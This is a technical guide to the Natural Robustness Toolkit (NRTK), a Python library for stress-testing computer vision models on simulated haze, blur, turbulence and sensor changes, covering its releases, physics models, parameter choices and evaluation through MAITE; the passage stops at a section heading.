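# The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK): testing computer vision on realistically degraded images

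## What NRTK is, who develops it and which release to use

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a free Python library for testing computer vision models, which classify images or find objects in them. It alters a tester's existing images to simulate the effects of haze, vibration, poor focus or a different camera. The tester then runs the model on the originals and the altered copies and compares the scores. Kitware, a software company in Clifton Park, New York, develops the library, and the US Department of Defense has paid for the work through an AI testing programme. Kitware also wrote nearly all the documentation, so most accounts of what NRTK does well come from the people who built it.

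### Why a good score on clean images can mislead

Developers usually train a vision model on part of a collection of labelled images and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the model works on images of that kind. If the collection consists of sharp aerial photographs taken on clear days, the score gives almost no information about how the model performs on other images. Haze lowers the contrast between a vehicle and the road, a vibrating camera mount smears edges, and a shorter focal length puts fewer pixels on the vehicle. The model relies on those edges and contrasts, so its accuracy can drop sharply although nothing in the scene has changed.

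One way to test a model on bad conditions is to photograph them. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), the two Kitware engineers who maintain NRTK, call such field data the gold standard but say it costs too much to collect for every condition that matters. Five levels of haze, five focus settings and four altitudes make a hundred combinations, each with its own flight and hand-drawn labels, and haze can't be produced on demand. Field data also can't be collected with a camera that hasn't been built. On its package page, *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, Kitware recommends the library to engineers who are designing a satellite or aircraft camera and want to compare sensors that are still hypothetical.

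Kitware designed NRTK to reuse labelled images. In NRTK, a perturbation is a controlled change to an image that imitates a real condition, and a perturber is the software object that applies it. If a perturbation shifts or resizes the image, the perturber can adjust the boxes around the labelled objects to match, so nobody has to redraw them. A tester can also run a parameter sweep, raising one setting step by step over the same images. Because only that setting changes, a fall in the score has one candidate cause, whereas field images from hazy and clear days also differ in traffic, light and season. The drawback is that the simulated haze is artificial. Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026) presents NRTK as a way to find out what needs closer examination in the early stages of evaluation, not as a replacement for operational testing.

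Natural robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when conditions such as fog, blur or sensor noise change the images. NRTK does not cover adversarial robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance when someone deliberately alters the image or scene to make it fail.

General augmentation libraries such as Albumentations also alter images, but developers use them mostly in training. Rotated, rescaled or noisy copies give a model more varied examples, and it hardly matters whether a real camera could have produced them. A tester needs to state how much vibration, or which lens, makes a detector stop being useful. Kitware argues in *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* that Albumentations and a similar library, imgaug, lack the physics-based and sensor-specific changes this requires. NRTK gets them from pyBSM, an open-source package that models how an optical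 system and sensor form an image. The tester can set focal length, aperture diameter or pixel pitch (the spacing of the sensor's pixels) and see how the picture would have looked.

That argument holds for the pyBSM perturbers but not for the whole library. Of the 27 perturbers that Kitware counts in the first stable release, twelve make ordinary changes to properties such as blur, noise and brightness, and a separate wrapper runs Albumentations' transformations inside NRTK. Someone who only wants to add Gaussian noise to a folder of pictures gains little by switching to NRTK.

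### The Pentagon programme behind it

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) funds NRTK. It is a programme of the Pentagon office that was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until November 2026. JATIC covers test and evaluation (T&E), the defence term for checking whether a system performs as required before and during use. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, each defence programme builds its own test tools, with little guarantee that they are mature or will work together. JATIC is meant to fix this by developing shared tools for use across the department.

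Kitware contributes two of them, NRTK and the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). NRTK grew out of earlier research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and mapping, on how human and machine vision correlate. XAITK came out of a programme of the military research agency DARPA. It produces saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Kitware has been exploring how to use the two together, by perturbing an image until the detector fails and then looking at the saliency map for a clue to the reason.

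Kitware (2024) announced a one-year, $2.2 million award for Phase II of JATIC on 7 November 2024, covering both toolkits. Around the same time, the package page for v0.15.1 listed a product owner from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, alongside Kitware's principal investigator and technical leads. Kitware's acknowledgement in NRTK gives the contract number as 519TC-23-9-2032. The same acknowledgement appears with release 1.1.0, about a year after a one-year award from late 2024 would have ended, so the acknowledgement alone does not show whether JATIC currently funds maintenance.

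On 14 August 2025 the Deputy Secretary of Defense put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO, 2025). On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The department said in its announcement that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships will continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a September order by President Trump that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It does not mark a new technical milestone, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

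JATIC is probably still running, though the evidence is thin. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* recommended JATIC's products for testing models and for making results reproducible and traceable, and CDAO still listed the programme on its testing page in July 2026. The November announcement names two other efforts, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, but not JATIC. Vincent also reports that the office has removed basic details of its priorities and structure from its website, which has moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. A team whose contract requires it to use JATIC tools should get written confirmation from the SIO that the programme is still running. For everyone else, the programme's status matters little, because the code is public and its licence would remain valid if the programme ended.

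### The releases, and what broke between them

Kitware's *v0.1.0* was a port of the earlier research code. In May 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *nrtk* entry listed the first release as five months old, so the package reached PyPI, the public index that pip installs Python software from, around the end of 2023.

NRTK used to have a companion package, nrtk-jatic, which connected it to MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), the JATIC library that defines common interfaces for models, datasets and metrics. Kitware copied that code into NRTK starting with v0.20.0, which Socket's *nrtk* showed as current in early March 2025. The companion's last release, Kitware's *v0.5.0*, came with a warning that the package would stop importing on 1 May 2025. Any tutorial that imports nrtk-jatic is therefore out of date. The first replacement path, `nrtk.interop.maite`, is also out of date because Kitware later made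 that module private and now exposes its classes from `nrtk.interop`.

The largest breaking change came in Kitware's *v0.27.0*, which was uploaded to conda-forge, a community package channel, on 16 February 2026, according to the channel's listing, *nrtk*. Kitware removed the scoring classes, the image-quality metrics and the code that ran a model over a series of perturbed images and graded the results. NRTK now only makes the images, and testers score models elsewhere, normally through MAITE. An older Kitware guide, *Getting Started with NRTK*, still describes model evaluation as one of three parts, so readers who follow it will look for functions that no longer exist.

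Kitware also changed many names in that release. `JitterOTFPerturber` became `JitterPerturber`, and the other optical classes also dropped `OTF` from their names. `LinspacePerturbImageFactory` became `PerturberLinspaceFactory`. Constructors stopped accepting positional arguments. These changes are annoying but harmless, because an old script stops with an error and the tester knows to fix it.

Two other changes need more care because they raise no error. Perturbers with a random element, such as noise, used to start from the same seed by default, so they produced the same noise on every run. Since v0.27.0 they use a fresh seed each time by default, and a tester who wants a repeatable result has to pass a seed. The other change fixed a bug in the factory that produces a single perturbation at a chosen strength. The factory had been turning fractional values into whole numbers, so a requested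 0.5 became 0. For anyone relying on a report made with an earlier version, it is worth checking whether the report used that factory, because some of its "perturbed" images may have had a strength of zero.

Version 1.0.0, the first stable release, appeared on conda-forge on 26 February 2026, hours after v0.27.2. Kitware states in its release notes, *v1.0.0*, that the two versions do not differ in function. From 1.0.0, Kitware follows semantic versioning, in which the last number changes for bug fixes, the middle number changes for new features that leave old code working, and only a change in the first number may break existing code. Four bug-fix releases followed, up to v1.0.4. By mid-November 2026, PyPI listed 1.1.0 as the current version.

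With v1.0.0, Kitware also promised that later releases would extend NRTK from still images to full-motion video. Its development documentation of July 2026, *Experimental*, defines an interface, `PerturbVideo`, that takes a sequence of frames with their timestamps and yields altered ones, but lists "No current experimental implementations." Users must import `nrtk.experimental` to enable the interface. Kitware's package page for 1.1.0 does not mention video. A video perturber may have arrived between July and November, but a tester should plan on still images unless the installed package includes one. Running an image perturber over a clip frame by frame does not fully substitute for a video perturber, because random effects such as noise or droplets will not carry over realistically from one frame to the next unless the tester arranges it.

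Version 1.1.0 is the sensible choice for new work, and code written for 1.0.0 should run on it unchanged. If a programme asks for a formally assessed release, v1.0.4 is safer because it is the release that Kitware reports as meeting JATIC's first maturity level. Versions below 1.0 are a poor choice for any new test.

### Installing it

NRTK is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, provided they keep the licence and its notices. It runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13 and can be installed with pip or from conda-forge. Kitware has tested installation on Unix and Linux. Windows users can download the same files but should expect to check that the installation works.

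The command `pip install nrtk` installs only a small core. Most perturbers need other software, which the user adds by naming "extras" in square brackets. Kitware set it up this way partly for hardened or restricted systems, which have strict rules about what can be installed and may require approval for every added package. For example, the extra for changing images with a generative model brings in PyTorch and several other large libraries, which someone testing only for camera vibration doesn't need. In v0.27.0, Kitware assigned the extras as follows:

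| Task | Extra to install |
|---|---|
| Lens, vibration, turbulence and sensor effects through pyBSM | `pybsm` |
| Simple blur | `graphics` or `headless` |
| Brightness, colour, contrast, sharpness | `pillow` |
| Noise | `skimage` |
| Random rotation and scaling | `albumentations`, with `graphics` or `headless` |
| Water droplets on the lens | `scipy` and `numba` |
| Changes made with a generative diffusion model | `diffusion` |
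| Testing through MAITE | `maite` |
| Running NRTK as a web service | `tools` |

`graphics` and `headless are two builds of OpenCV, an image library. The headless build leaves out the code for opening windows, so it suits a server without a display. Only one of them should be installed. If an extra is missing, the perturber stops with a message that names the package to add, so a wrong guess takes a minute to fix.

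It helps to specify the version in the install command. For a test of optical effects through MAITE, that would be `pip install "nrtk[pybsm,maite]==1.1.0"`. The test report should give the same version number, because another version may produce different images from the same script. The 1.1.0 files on PyPI have no provenance record, the signed statement that ties a download to the build it came from. PyPI does publish checksums, and a site with stricter security rules can build the package from source.

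### Finding a way into the documentation

Kitware organizes the documentation by purpose, with a getting-started page, tutorials, how-to guides for single tasks, explanations of the ideas, and a reference for every class. A separate page, Validation and Trust, describes what Kitware has and has not checked. Version 1.0.0 came with 19 example notebooks, which combine text and runnable code. Readers should use the version of each notebook that matches their installed release, because the site also carries documentation for the unreleased development branch.

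The best starting point for a newcomer who knows a little Python is Kitware's *NRTK End-to-End Overview*, which builds one working perturber and then a series of them. The notebook from RichardWebster and Veenhuis's webinar is a good next step, going from installation through a parameter sweep to a light robustness evaluation with MAITE. Notebooks such as Kitware's *Apply Photometric Perturbations* list the extras they need near the top, and installing those before running anything saves time. People who would rather not program can try the perturbations in NRTK-Explorer, a demonstration application with a graphical interface.

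Testers who already know which condition they are worried about can skip most of this. The T&E guides start from eight operational risks, including haze, high-frequency vibration and an out-of-focus target, and an interactive matrix links each risk to the perturbation that simulates it.

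## How to choose and set the image changes

A test starts from the conditions that the camera will meet. A traffic camera on a pole sways in the wind and collects rain on its lens, while a camera on a high-flying aircraft looks through kilometres of moving air. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* is a list of such conditions, and for nine of them Kitware gives a perturber and the settings to adjust first:

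| Condition | Perturber | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Very bright or very dark scene | `BrightnessPerturber` | `factor` |
| High-frequency vibration | `JitterPerturber` | `s_x`, `s_y` (vibration angles) |
| Water droplets on the lens | `WaterDropletPerturber` | `size_range`, `num_drops` |
| Mist, fog or snow | `HazePerturber` | `factor`, `depth_map` |
| Noise | scikit-image noise perturbers or `PybsmPerturber` | `amount`, `seed` |
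| Wide-angle lens distortion | `RadialDistortionPerturber` | `k` |
| Different resolution or optics | `PybsmPerturber` | `f`, `D`, `p_x` (focal length, aperture diameter, pixel pitch) |
| Target out of focus | `DefocusPerturber` | `w_x`, `w_y` (blur radii) |
| Atmospheric turbulence | `TurbulenceAperturePerturber` | `altitude`, `D`, `int_time` (exposure time) |

Kitware also rates each condition as high or low severity, without explaining why. It rates droplets high and poor focus low, which will be wrong for many cameras. It makes more sense to rank the conditions by how often they will affect the camera in question and how serious the consequences of missing an object would be.

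Another dozen conditions on the list have no perturber, including glare, shadows, clouds, dirt on the lens, a camera's switch to night mode, a viewing angle missing from the training data, and video faults such as codec errors and dropped frames. Kitware suggests the Albumentations wrapper for some effects that NRTK lacks. Its robustness guide includes compression among the effects NRTK can model, but neither the risk list nor the v1.0.0 catalogue has a dedicated perturber for it. If one of these conditions matters for the camera, the tester needs real footage or another tool, and the condition should be listed as untested in the test report.

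The 27 perturbers in v1.0.0 cover more than the risk list. Kitware classes twelve as photometric: three blurs (average, Gaussian and median), four adjustments (brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness) and five kinds of noise. Four geometric perturbers crop, shift, rotate or scale the image. They can't reproduce a new viewing angle, because a rotated picture still shows the same side of the vehicle. Two environmental perturbers add haze and droplets, and one experimental perturber uses a generative diffusion model. Kitware counts eight optical perturbers but names only seven in the release notes: the full pyBSM sensor model, defocus, jitter, turbulence, detector, circular aperture and radial distortion.

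### How the physics-based perturbers work

The named optical perturbers, except radial distortion, use pyBSM, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory created and Kitware now maintains. According to pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts*, a simulation needs a sensor (lens, pixels and noise), a scenario (altitude, distance, weather and wind), and a reference image with its ground sample distance (GSD), the length in the scene that one pixel covers.

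pyBSM computes an optical transfer function (OTF) from the sensor and scenario. An image can be described as a sum of striped patterns, from broad to fine, and the OTF gives the fraction of contrast that each pattern keeps after passing through the air, lens and sensor. Turbulence, vibration, lens diffraction, poor focus and pixel width each have an OTF, and pyBSM multiplies these to get the OTF of the whole system. Filtering the reference image with the system OTF removes fine detail first, which makes the image look blurred.

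The method assumes that the blur is the same across the whole picture, as pyBSM's reference for the OTF functions states. It can't represent a lens that is sharp in the centre and soft in the corners, nor can it represent noise or geometric distortion. This is why radial distortion has a separate perturber that moves pixels instead of blurring them.

`PybsmPerturber`, the full sensor model, goes further than the filter. It resamples the image to the pixel grid of the simulated camera, adds sensor noise and rounds each brightness value to a level that the sensor can record. The new GSD follows from simple geometry:

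GSD = pixel pitch × range ÷ focal length

Range here means the straight-line distance from camera to target, √(altitude² + ground range²). In an example from NRTK's *Load Default pyBSM Parameters*, the ground range of a photographed tank rises from 0 to 4 km. The tank is 3.19 m wide and spans 160 pixels in the original image. pyBSM documents a drone camera with 3.45 µm pixels and a 24 mm lens, flown at an altitude of 100 m. At 4 km, one of its pixels covers 58 cm, so the tank is only five or six pixels wide.

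The other end of that sweep shows the model's main limit, which is that it can only degrade an image. At zero ground range the simulated camera has a GSD of 1.4 cm, finer than the original photograph's 2 cm, and pyBSM can't supply the missing detail. It also treats the reference image as perfect, so any blur already in the original adds to the simulated blur. Test images should therefore be sharper than anything the simulated camera could produce.

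Changing the range does not change the viewpoint either. An overhead photograph remains an overhead view at 4 km, although a real drone at that distance would see the tank almost from the side. According to pyBSM's reference for the filtering function, changing the range causes no trouble for satellite images because the height differences on the ground are negligible. In a street scene, the foreground and background would change size by different amounts, which the model doesn't reproduce. The reference's advice is to use the GSD and range of the object of interest and accept errors elsewhere.

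The noise settings need attention because a tester who enters only a lens and a pixel size simulates a camera with almost perfect electronics. In pyBSM, read noise and dark current, two sources of electronic noise, default to zero, and bit depth defaults to 100, far beyond any real sensor. NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* varies bit depth from 1 to 16 and gives the example of a model trained on 16-bit images and deployed on a low-power 4-bit sensor, which can record only 16 levels. The source picture is a JPEG with 256 levels per colour channel, so tests at 10 or more bits can't reveal much because there is no extra information to record.

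### From a vibration angle to a blur in pixels

Vibration is a good case for seeing how a setting relates to a picture. NRTK's *Apply Optical Perturbations* describes the camera's pointing error during an exposure as a Gaussian random process with a mean of zero. The corresponding OTF is also Gaussian:

H(u, v) = exp[−2π²(s_x²u² + s_y²v²)]

Here u and v measure the fineness of the pattern in cycles per radian, and s_x and s_y are the root-mean-square (rms) vibration angles in radians. The original equation that pyBSM implements contains an error, and pyBSM's reference page warns that π must be squared in the exponent, as it is above.

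Few people can picture an angle of 0.0003 radians, so it helps to convert it. Multiplying the angle by the range gives the blur on the ground, and dividing by the GSD gives it in pixels:

blur in pixels = vibration angle × range ÷ GSD

In NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk*, Kitware labels vibration of 0.0003 radians as light, 0.0005 as medium and 0.001 as heavy. At a range of 100 m and a GSD of 3 cm, those angles produce blurs of 1, 1.7 and 3.3 pixels. Even a one-pixel blur is substantial. By the formula, it leaves 82% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every ten pixels, but less than 1% in stripes that repeat every two.

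The code example on the same page uses a much smaller angle, 8e-6 radians, with the same GSD. At 100 m, the blur would be 0.03 pixels, too small to see. At 9,000 m, the altitude in an older NRTK tutorial, it would be 2.4 pixels. Kitware shows a visibly blurred result, which suggests a long default range, but NRTK's *JitterPerturber* class reference mentions default sensor and scenario values without giving them. A tester should pass the altitude and ground range explicitly and read them back with `get_config()`. Calling the perturber with no arguments adds no vibration, because both angles default to zero.

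The same arithmetic is useful for checking ready-made configurations. pyBSM's worked drone example sets vibration to 8e-3 radians, about half a degree. At 100 m that smears each point by 80 cm, or 55 pixels, enough to wipe out most vehicles. Two other values look wrong as well:

- The aperture is 8.75 mm, which the page gives as f/4. For the 24 mm lens in the example, f/4 would be 6 mm. The figure of 8.75 mm fits the 35 mm lens used as an illustration earlier on the page.
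- The drift rate is 0.0025 radians per second. A drone flying at 15 m/s and 100 m above the ground turns its line of sight by 0.15 radians per second. The smaller figure is roughly the angle covered in one 17-millisecond exposure, so someone seems to have entered the drift per exposure in place of the drift per second.

Kitware sends users of NRTK's `blackfly` preset to this page to see how the preset was derived. Anyone who loads the preset should print its values and check them before running a test.

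### Setting parameters when the camera is unknown

Public datasets rarely include lens specifications, so NRTK's resolution and noise notebook estimates how a street scene from VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, was captured. It divides the average height of a person, 1.7 m, by 58 pixels, the average height of the boxes that the detector drew around people, to get a GSD of 0.029 m. It then assumes an altitude of 75 m and passes both numbers to a pyBSM function, `estimate_capture_parameters`, which fills in plausible values for the sensor and scenario. Comments in the code mark several of these values as guesses, including the dark current and a vibration of a quarter of a pixel.

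The first step works with any object of known size. For the tank photograph, Kitware divides the vehicle's width of 3.19 m by 160 pixels and gets 0.020 m per pixel. When the camera looks down at an angle, a vehicle gives a better estimate than a person, because people appear shortened. Seen from 45 degrees above, a person 1.7 m tall appears only as tall as a 1.2 m object facing the camera. If the VisDrone picture was taken at that angle, the true GSD was about 0.021 m and the estimate is 40% too high.

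Errors in the assumed altitude or GSD carry over directly into the simulated blur. If the GSD is 40% too high, the vibration is about 30% too weak in pixels. If the drone flew at 150 m and the tester assumed 75 m, the blur is half what it should be. These errors matter less when comparing two models on identical images, but they matter a great deal for a claim such as "the detector fails above 3e-4 radians". To support such a claim, the tester should repeat the sweep with low and high estimates of altitude and GSD, and report the blur in pixels beside the angle. If the conclusion changes between the two estimates, the tester should find out which camera took the images.

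### Turbulence

Warm and cool pockets of air bend light by different amounts. NRTK controls the strength of this effect with `cn2_at_1m`, a measure of how much the air's refractive index varies near the ground. The default is 1.7e-14. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Atmospheric Turbulence Perturbations*, Kitware raises the value in eight steps to 9.35e-11 and keeps the other settings fixed.

For the example image, turbulence values below 1.7e-14 return the original picture, so a sweep that starts lower wastes its first steps. Values above roughly 1e-7 can make the picture look less turbulent again or come out blank. If the picture looks less turbulent, someone who plots scores without checking the pictures could wrongly conclude that the model recovers in extreme turbulence. Kitware reports these limits for one image, so testers using other images have to find the usable range by eye.

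Kitware writes that the other parameters come from the original image, but the code passes only `cn2_at_1m`, so the perturber uses its defaults for the rest. These include an altitude and range of 250 m, although the other notebook places the same photograph at 75 m. The optical notebook has an error that is easier to copy by accident. It sets the wavelengths to 0.50e-10 and 0.66e-10 metres, which are X-rays, instead of the visible-light defaults of 0.50e-6 and 0.66e-6.

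The perturber also leaves out the shimmer seen over hot roads. In the risk list, Kitware describes turbulence as localized distortion, but an OTF blurs the whole image evenly and can't bend one part of a vehicle's outline while leaving the next part straight.

### Haze, droplets and brightness

The simpler perturbers don't need a description of the camera. The haze perturber, for example, mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the sky, and the share of sky colour grows with the haze factor and the distance in the depth map. The standard equation for such models is result = t × scene + (1 − t) × sky, where t is the fraction of light that gets through the haze. The perturber doesn't model full atmospheric physics or effects that vary with wavelength, according to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*.

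Its defaults suit aerial images better than street scenes. Without a depth map, every pixel is treated as equally distant, so a car ten metres away fades as much as the hills behind it. This is tolerable in aerial images, but Kitware lists fog as a risk for ground and sea cameras, where distance varies most. The default sky colour is the average colour of the image, so a photograph of a green field gets greenish fog. For ground-level tests, a depth map and a grey or white sky colour are worth supplying. Kitware calls a factor of 1.0 medium haze, but the factor has no physical unit, so it can't be derived from a requirement such as "visibility of 2 km". pyBSM has a separate haze setting, `ihaze`, in which 1 means 23 km of rural visibility and 2 means 5 km.

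`WaterDropletPerturber` imitates how each drop bends the light behind it, distorting patches of the picture and leaving the rest clear. The tester chooses the number of drops and their range of sizes. Neither setting corresponds to a rate of rainfall, so the tester has to decide what counts as "heavy rain". NRTK has no perturber for dirt or smears on the lens, which are a separate risk.

The brightness setting is a multiplier. checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, a guide to running NRTK through another testing tool, explains that a factor of 0.5 halves the brightness. Darkening a daytime photograph this way imitates dusk poorly because the photograph keeps the clean detail of daylight. In a dark scene, a real sensor collects less light while its read noise stays the same, so the picture becomes grainy as well as dim. Some cameras also switch to monochrome. Adding noise to the darkened photograph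 brings it closer to a real dusk image, and the full sensor model offers more control over how much noise is added.

### Building a sweep and combining effects

NRTK has four factories, which create a series of perturbers so that the tester doesn't have to write each one out. `PerturberStepFactory` raises a setting by a fixed amount. `PerturberLinspaceFactory` divides a range into a chosen number of evenly spaced values. `PerturberOneStepFactory` makes a single perturber at one strength. `PerturberMultivariateFactory` takes lists of values for one or more settings. In the tank example, the central part looks like this:

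```python
PerturberMultivariateFactory(
    perturber=PybsmPerturber,
    theta_keys=["ground_range"],
    thetas=[[0, 100, 500, 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000]],
    perturber_kwargs=sensor_and_scenario,
)
```

Evenly spaced values work for brightness but poorly for turbulence. If eight values are evenly spaced from 1.7e-14 to 1e-10, the second is about 1.4e-11, so the test skips nearly everything between calm air and very strong turbulence. The multivariate factory accepts an explicit list even for a single setting, so the tester can instead choose each value by multiplying the previous one.

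Kitware advises keeping the range within what the camera could really encounter. Beyond some point, a stronger setting changes nothing because the blur has already removed everything the model could use. A short trial with a few widely spaced values will usually show where performance changes, and a finer sweep can then cover that range. Sweeping two settings together takes many more runs, but it can be necessary because, as Kitware warns, the effects don't simply add up. A detector might cope with mild haze or mild vibration alone but fail when both are present.

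`ComposePerturber` chains perturbers so that each one works on the output of the last. Blur applied after noise smooths the noise away, but in a real camera the lens blurs the image before the sensor adds noise. A sensible chain therefore applies haze first, then lens and vibration effects, then sensor noise. Several optical effects are better set inside one `PybsmPerturber`, which combines their OTFs in a single calculation. Chaining `JitterPerturber` with a full sensor model that already includes vibration would count the vibration twice. Validation is needed to check whether a chain of separately simulated effects resembles the real combination.

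The tester should set a fixed seed for noise, since NRTK now draws a new one by default. Using the same seed at every strength in a sweep prevents a change of seed from affecting the comparison. A single seed can still make results on a given set of images unusually good or bad, so the tester should repeat the sweep with several seeds and record each one with the settings.

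## How to run a test with MAITE and read the result

NRTK only makes the altered images, so Kitware's notebooks use MAITE to run the model on them and score its output. MAITE addresses a common problem in testing, which is that running one team's detector on another team's dataset usually requires conversion code. MAITE's developers describe writing this code as time-consuming and the code itself as fragile.

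### The four parts of a test

MAITE (2025) defines what each part of a test takes in and gives back. In object detection, the parts work as follows:

- The model takes images and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score.
- The dataset supplies each image with its reference boxes and some metadata, such as an ID.
- The augmentation takes images, reference boxes and metadata and returns altered versions.
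- The metric compares the model's boxes with the reference boxes and computes a score.

MAITE's `evaluate` function takes each image from the dataset, applies the augmentation, runs the model and passes the results to the metric.

A perturber needs an adapter to work as an augmentation, partly because MAITE puts an image's colour channels first and NRTK puts them last. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* lists two adapters, one for classification and one for detection. With the detection adapter, the core of a haze sweep is a few lines:

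```python
for factor in haze_values:
    augmentation = MAITEObjectDetectionAugmentation(
        augment=HazePerturber(factor=factor),
        augment_id=f"haze-{factor:.2f}",
    )
    metric.reset()
    result, _, _ = evaluate(
        model=model, dataset=dataset,
        augmentation=augmentation, metric=metric,
    )
```

Only the augmentation changes between runs, so a lower score can only come from the haze. The metric stores predictions until `reset()` clears them. Without that line, predictions from light haze would mix with the results for heavy haze.

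Much of the code in Kitware's notebooks wraps a YOLO detector and a scoring function to fit MAITE's definitions. MAITE's *interop* lists ready-made wrappers for both in version 0.9.4, so many testers won't need to write their own. `evaluate` returns the altered images only if `return_augmented_data=True` is passed. Saving a few at each strength is a good way to check that they look right.

checkmaite packages the same test as a single function called `NrtkRobustness`. The tester supplies a model, a dataset, a metric and a perturber factory, and checkmaite runs every strength and writes a report. Its tutorial tests a detector at five levels of blur on a handful of VisDrone images. This is convenient for routine tests, but checkmaite saves only the scores, so anyone who wants to inspect the altered images has to make them again. Sweeping several settings together also takes time: three settings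 with five values each require 125 passes through the dataset.

### Kitware's worked example

In their April 2026 webinar, RichardWebster and Veenhuis imagine a test engineer who has to certify a drone's detector and is worried about fog and rain. They use one VisDrone image, 960 by 540 pixels, and YOLO11n, the smallest detector in the YOLO11 family. They install the `maite` and `waterdroplet` extras. (`waterdroplet` replaces the separate `scipy` and `numba` extras of v0.27.0.)

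On the clean image, the detector finds 5 people, 15 cars, 1 motorcycle and 2 trucks. These 23 detections become the reference for every later run.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis then run an identity check. A haze factor of 0 leaves the image unchanged, so the detector should find the same 23 objects and score 1.0, which it does. A lower score would point to a fault in the set-up. But the check can't catch a mistake that affects both runs. YOLO takes colour channels in the order blue, green, red, and a tester who supplied them in the wrong order both times would still get 1.0.

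### What the score measures

The score is mAP@50, or mean average precision at an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of the same size and shape have an IoU of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a reference box that no other detection has already matched.

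For each class, the metric goes through the detections from most to least confident. At each step it computes precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of reference boxes found so far. With Kitware's settings, it then averages the best precision available at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, to get the average precision for the class. The mAP is the mean of these values over all classes.

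Every class therefore counts equally, however many objects it contains. If the detector misses one of the 15 cars, its recall stops at 14 ÷ 15, or 0.93. It reaches ten of the 11 recall levels, so the average precision for cars is 10 ÷ 11. The motorcycle is the only one of its class, so missing it brings that class to zero. Assuming no false detections, the arithmetic for this image is:

| Missed object | Average precision for the class | mAP |
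|---|---|---|
| One of 15 cars | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| One of 5 persons | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| One of 2 trucks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| The only motorcycle | 0 | 0.75 |

A score of 0.75 could mean that the detector missed one motorcycle or that it missed all 15 cars. Readers need the score for each class as well as the total, and with so few objects, a count of what the detector missed is even more useful.

The total can also hide false alarms. Under the usual rules for mAP, a class with no reference boxes is left out of the average, so the total does not fall if the detector reports a bus in a test set with no reference boxes for buses. A tester who cares about false alarms should count them separately.

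The score measures consistency, not accuracy, because the reference is the model's own output on the clean image. A poor detector that makes the same mistakes every time would therefore score well. If the detector mistakes a shed for a truck in both the clean and the hazy image, the mistake counts as correct. If it misses a car in the clean image but finds it in a slightly altered one, the car counts as a false detection.

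### The haze and droplet results

RichardWebster and Veenhuis test 30 haze factors, evenly spaced from 0 to 2.7. The score falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero near 2.5. Small objects (less than 32 × 32 pixels) disappear before medium ones (up to 96 × 96). They suggest reporting that the model copes with light haze, that a factor of about 1.0 already erases small and background detections, and that operations above 1.5 would need mitigation or further training. One picture can't support such precise limits. The motorcycle alone accounts for a quarter of the score, so removing it would change the curve.

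The explanation of the haze result also doesn't match the code. RichardWebster and Veenhuis write that objects near the bottom of the frame remain detectable in heavier haze because their depth map makes the haze densest at the horizon. But the sweep code they show creates `HazePerturber(factor=f)` without a depth map, which makes the haze equally thick everywhere. Size is a more likely explanation, since objects near the bottom of a drone picture taken at an angle are usually closer and look larger.

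The rain test uses 15 droplet counts from 0 to 275. The score falls as the count rises, but less smoothly than with haze, because the drops' positions also matter. A drop over the motorcycle can lower the score more than several drops over the road. The detector also misses some fully visible objects when nearby drops blur their surroundings.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend checking the droplet result with several random seeds, although their sweep uses only seed 0. Testing each droplet count with ten seeds would take 150 runs and give an average and a spread for each. If the spread at 100 drops is wider than the difference between the averages at 100 and 120 drops, the curve can't show whether the 20 extra drops had any effect.

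### Turbulence, pixel size and bit depth

Kitware uses the same picture and detector in the NRTK notebook on turbulence and the NRTK notebook on resolution and noise:

| Setting | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, `cn2_at_1m` | 30, from 1.7e-14 to 1.7e-12 | Falls quickly at first and is close to 0 by about 1.6e-12 |
| Pixel size | 30, from 20 to 200 µm | Falls overall, while the score for persons stays near 0.5 for most of the range |
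| Bit depth | 16, from 1 to 16 bits | Stays at 1.0 above 9 or 10 bits, with large losses below |

As turbulence increases, the detector starts missing trucks and the motorcycle before it misses people and cars. Kitware suggests this is because blurred trucks start to look like cars and the motorcycle is small. The 30 values are evenly spaced, so few of them lie in the range where the score falls fastest.

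As pixel size increases, medium objects lose their score sooner than small ones, the reverse of what happens with haze and turbulence. Kitware attributes this to medium objects shrinking until the detector confuses them with small ones. The notebook's plotting could also produce this result. Larger pixels make a smaller output image, and NRTK's adapter shrinks the reference boxes to match. Once every reference box covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, no medium objects remain to score. The metric then returns −1, meaning "could not compute", and the notebook plots that as 0. Printing the raw values would show whether the detector failed or the category was empty.

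Kitware also describes the scores for each object size as averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The code sets only one threshold, 0.5, which accepts loosely placed boxes that would fail at 0.95. The scores are therefore more lenient than the description implies, and they aren't comparable with published detector scores that average over the whole range.

### When a perturbation moves the objects

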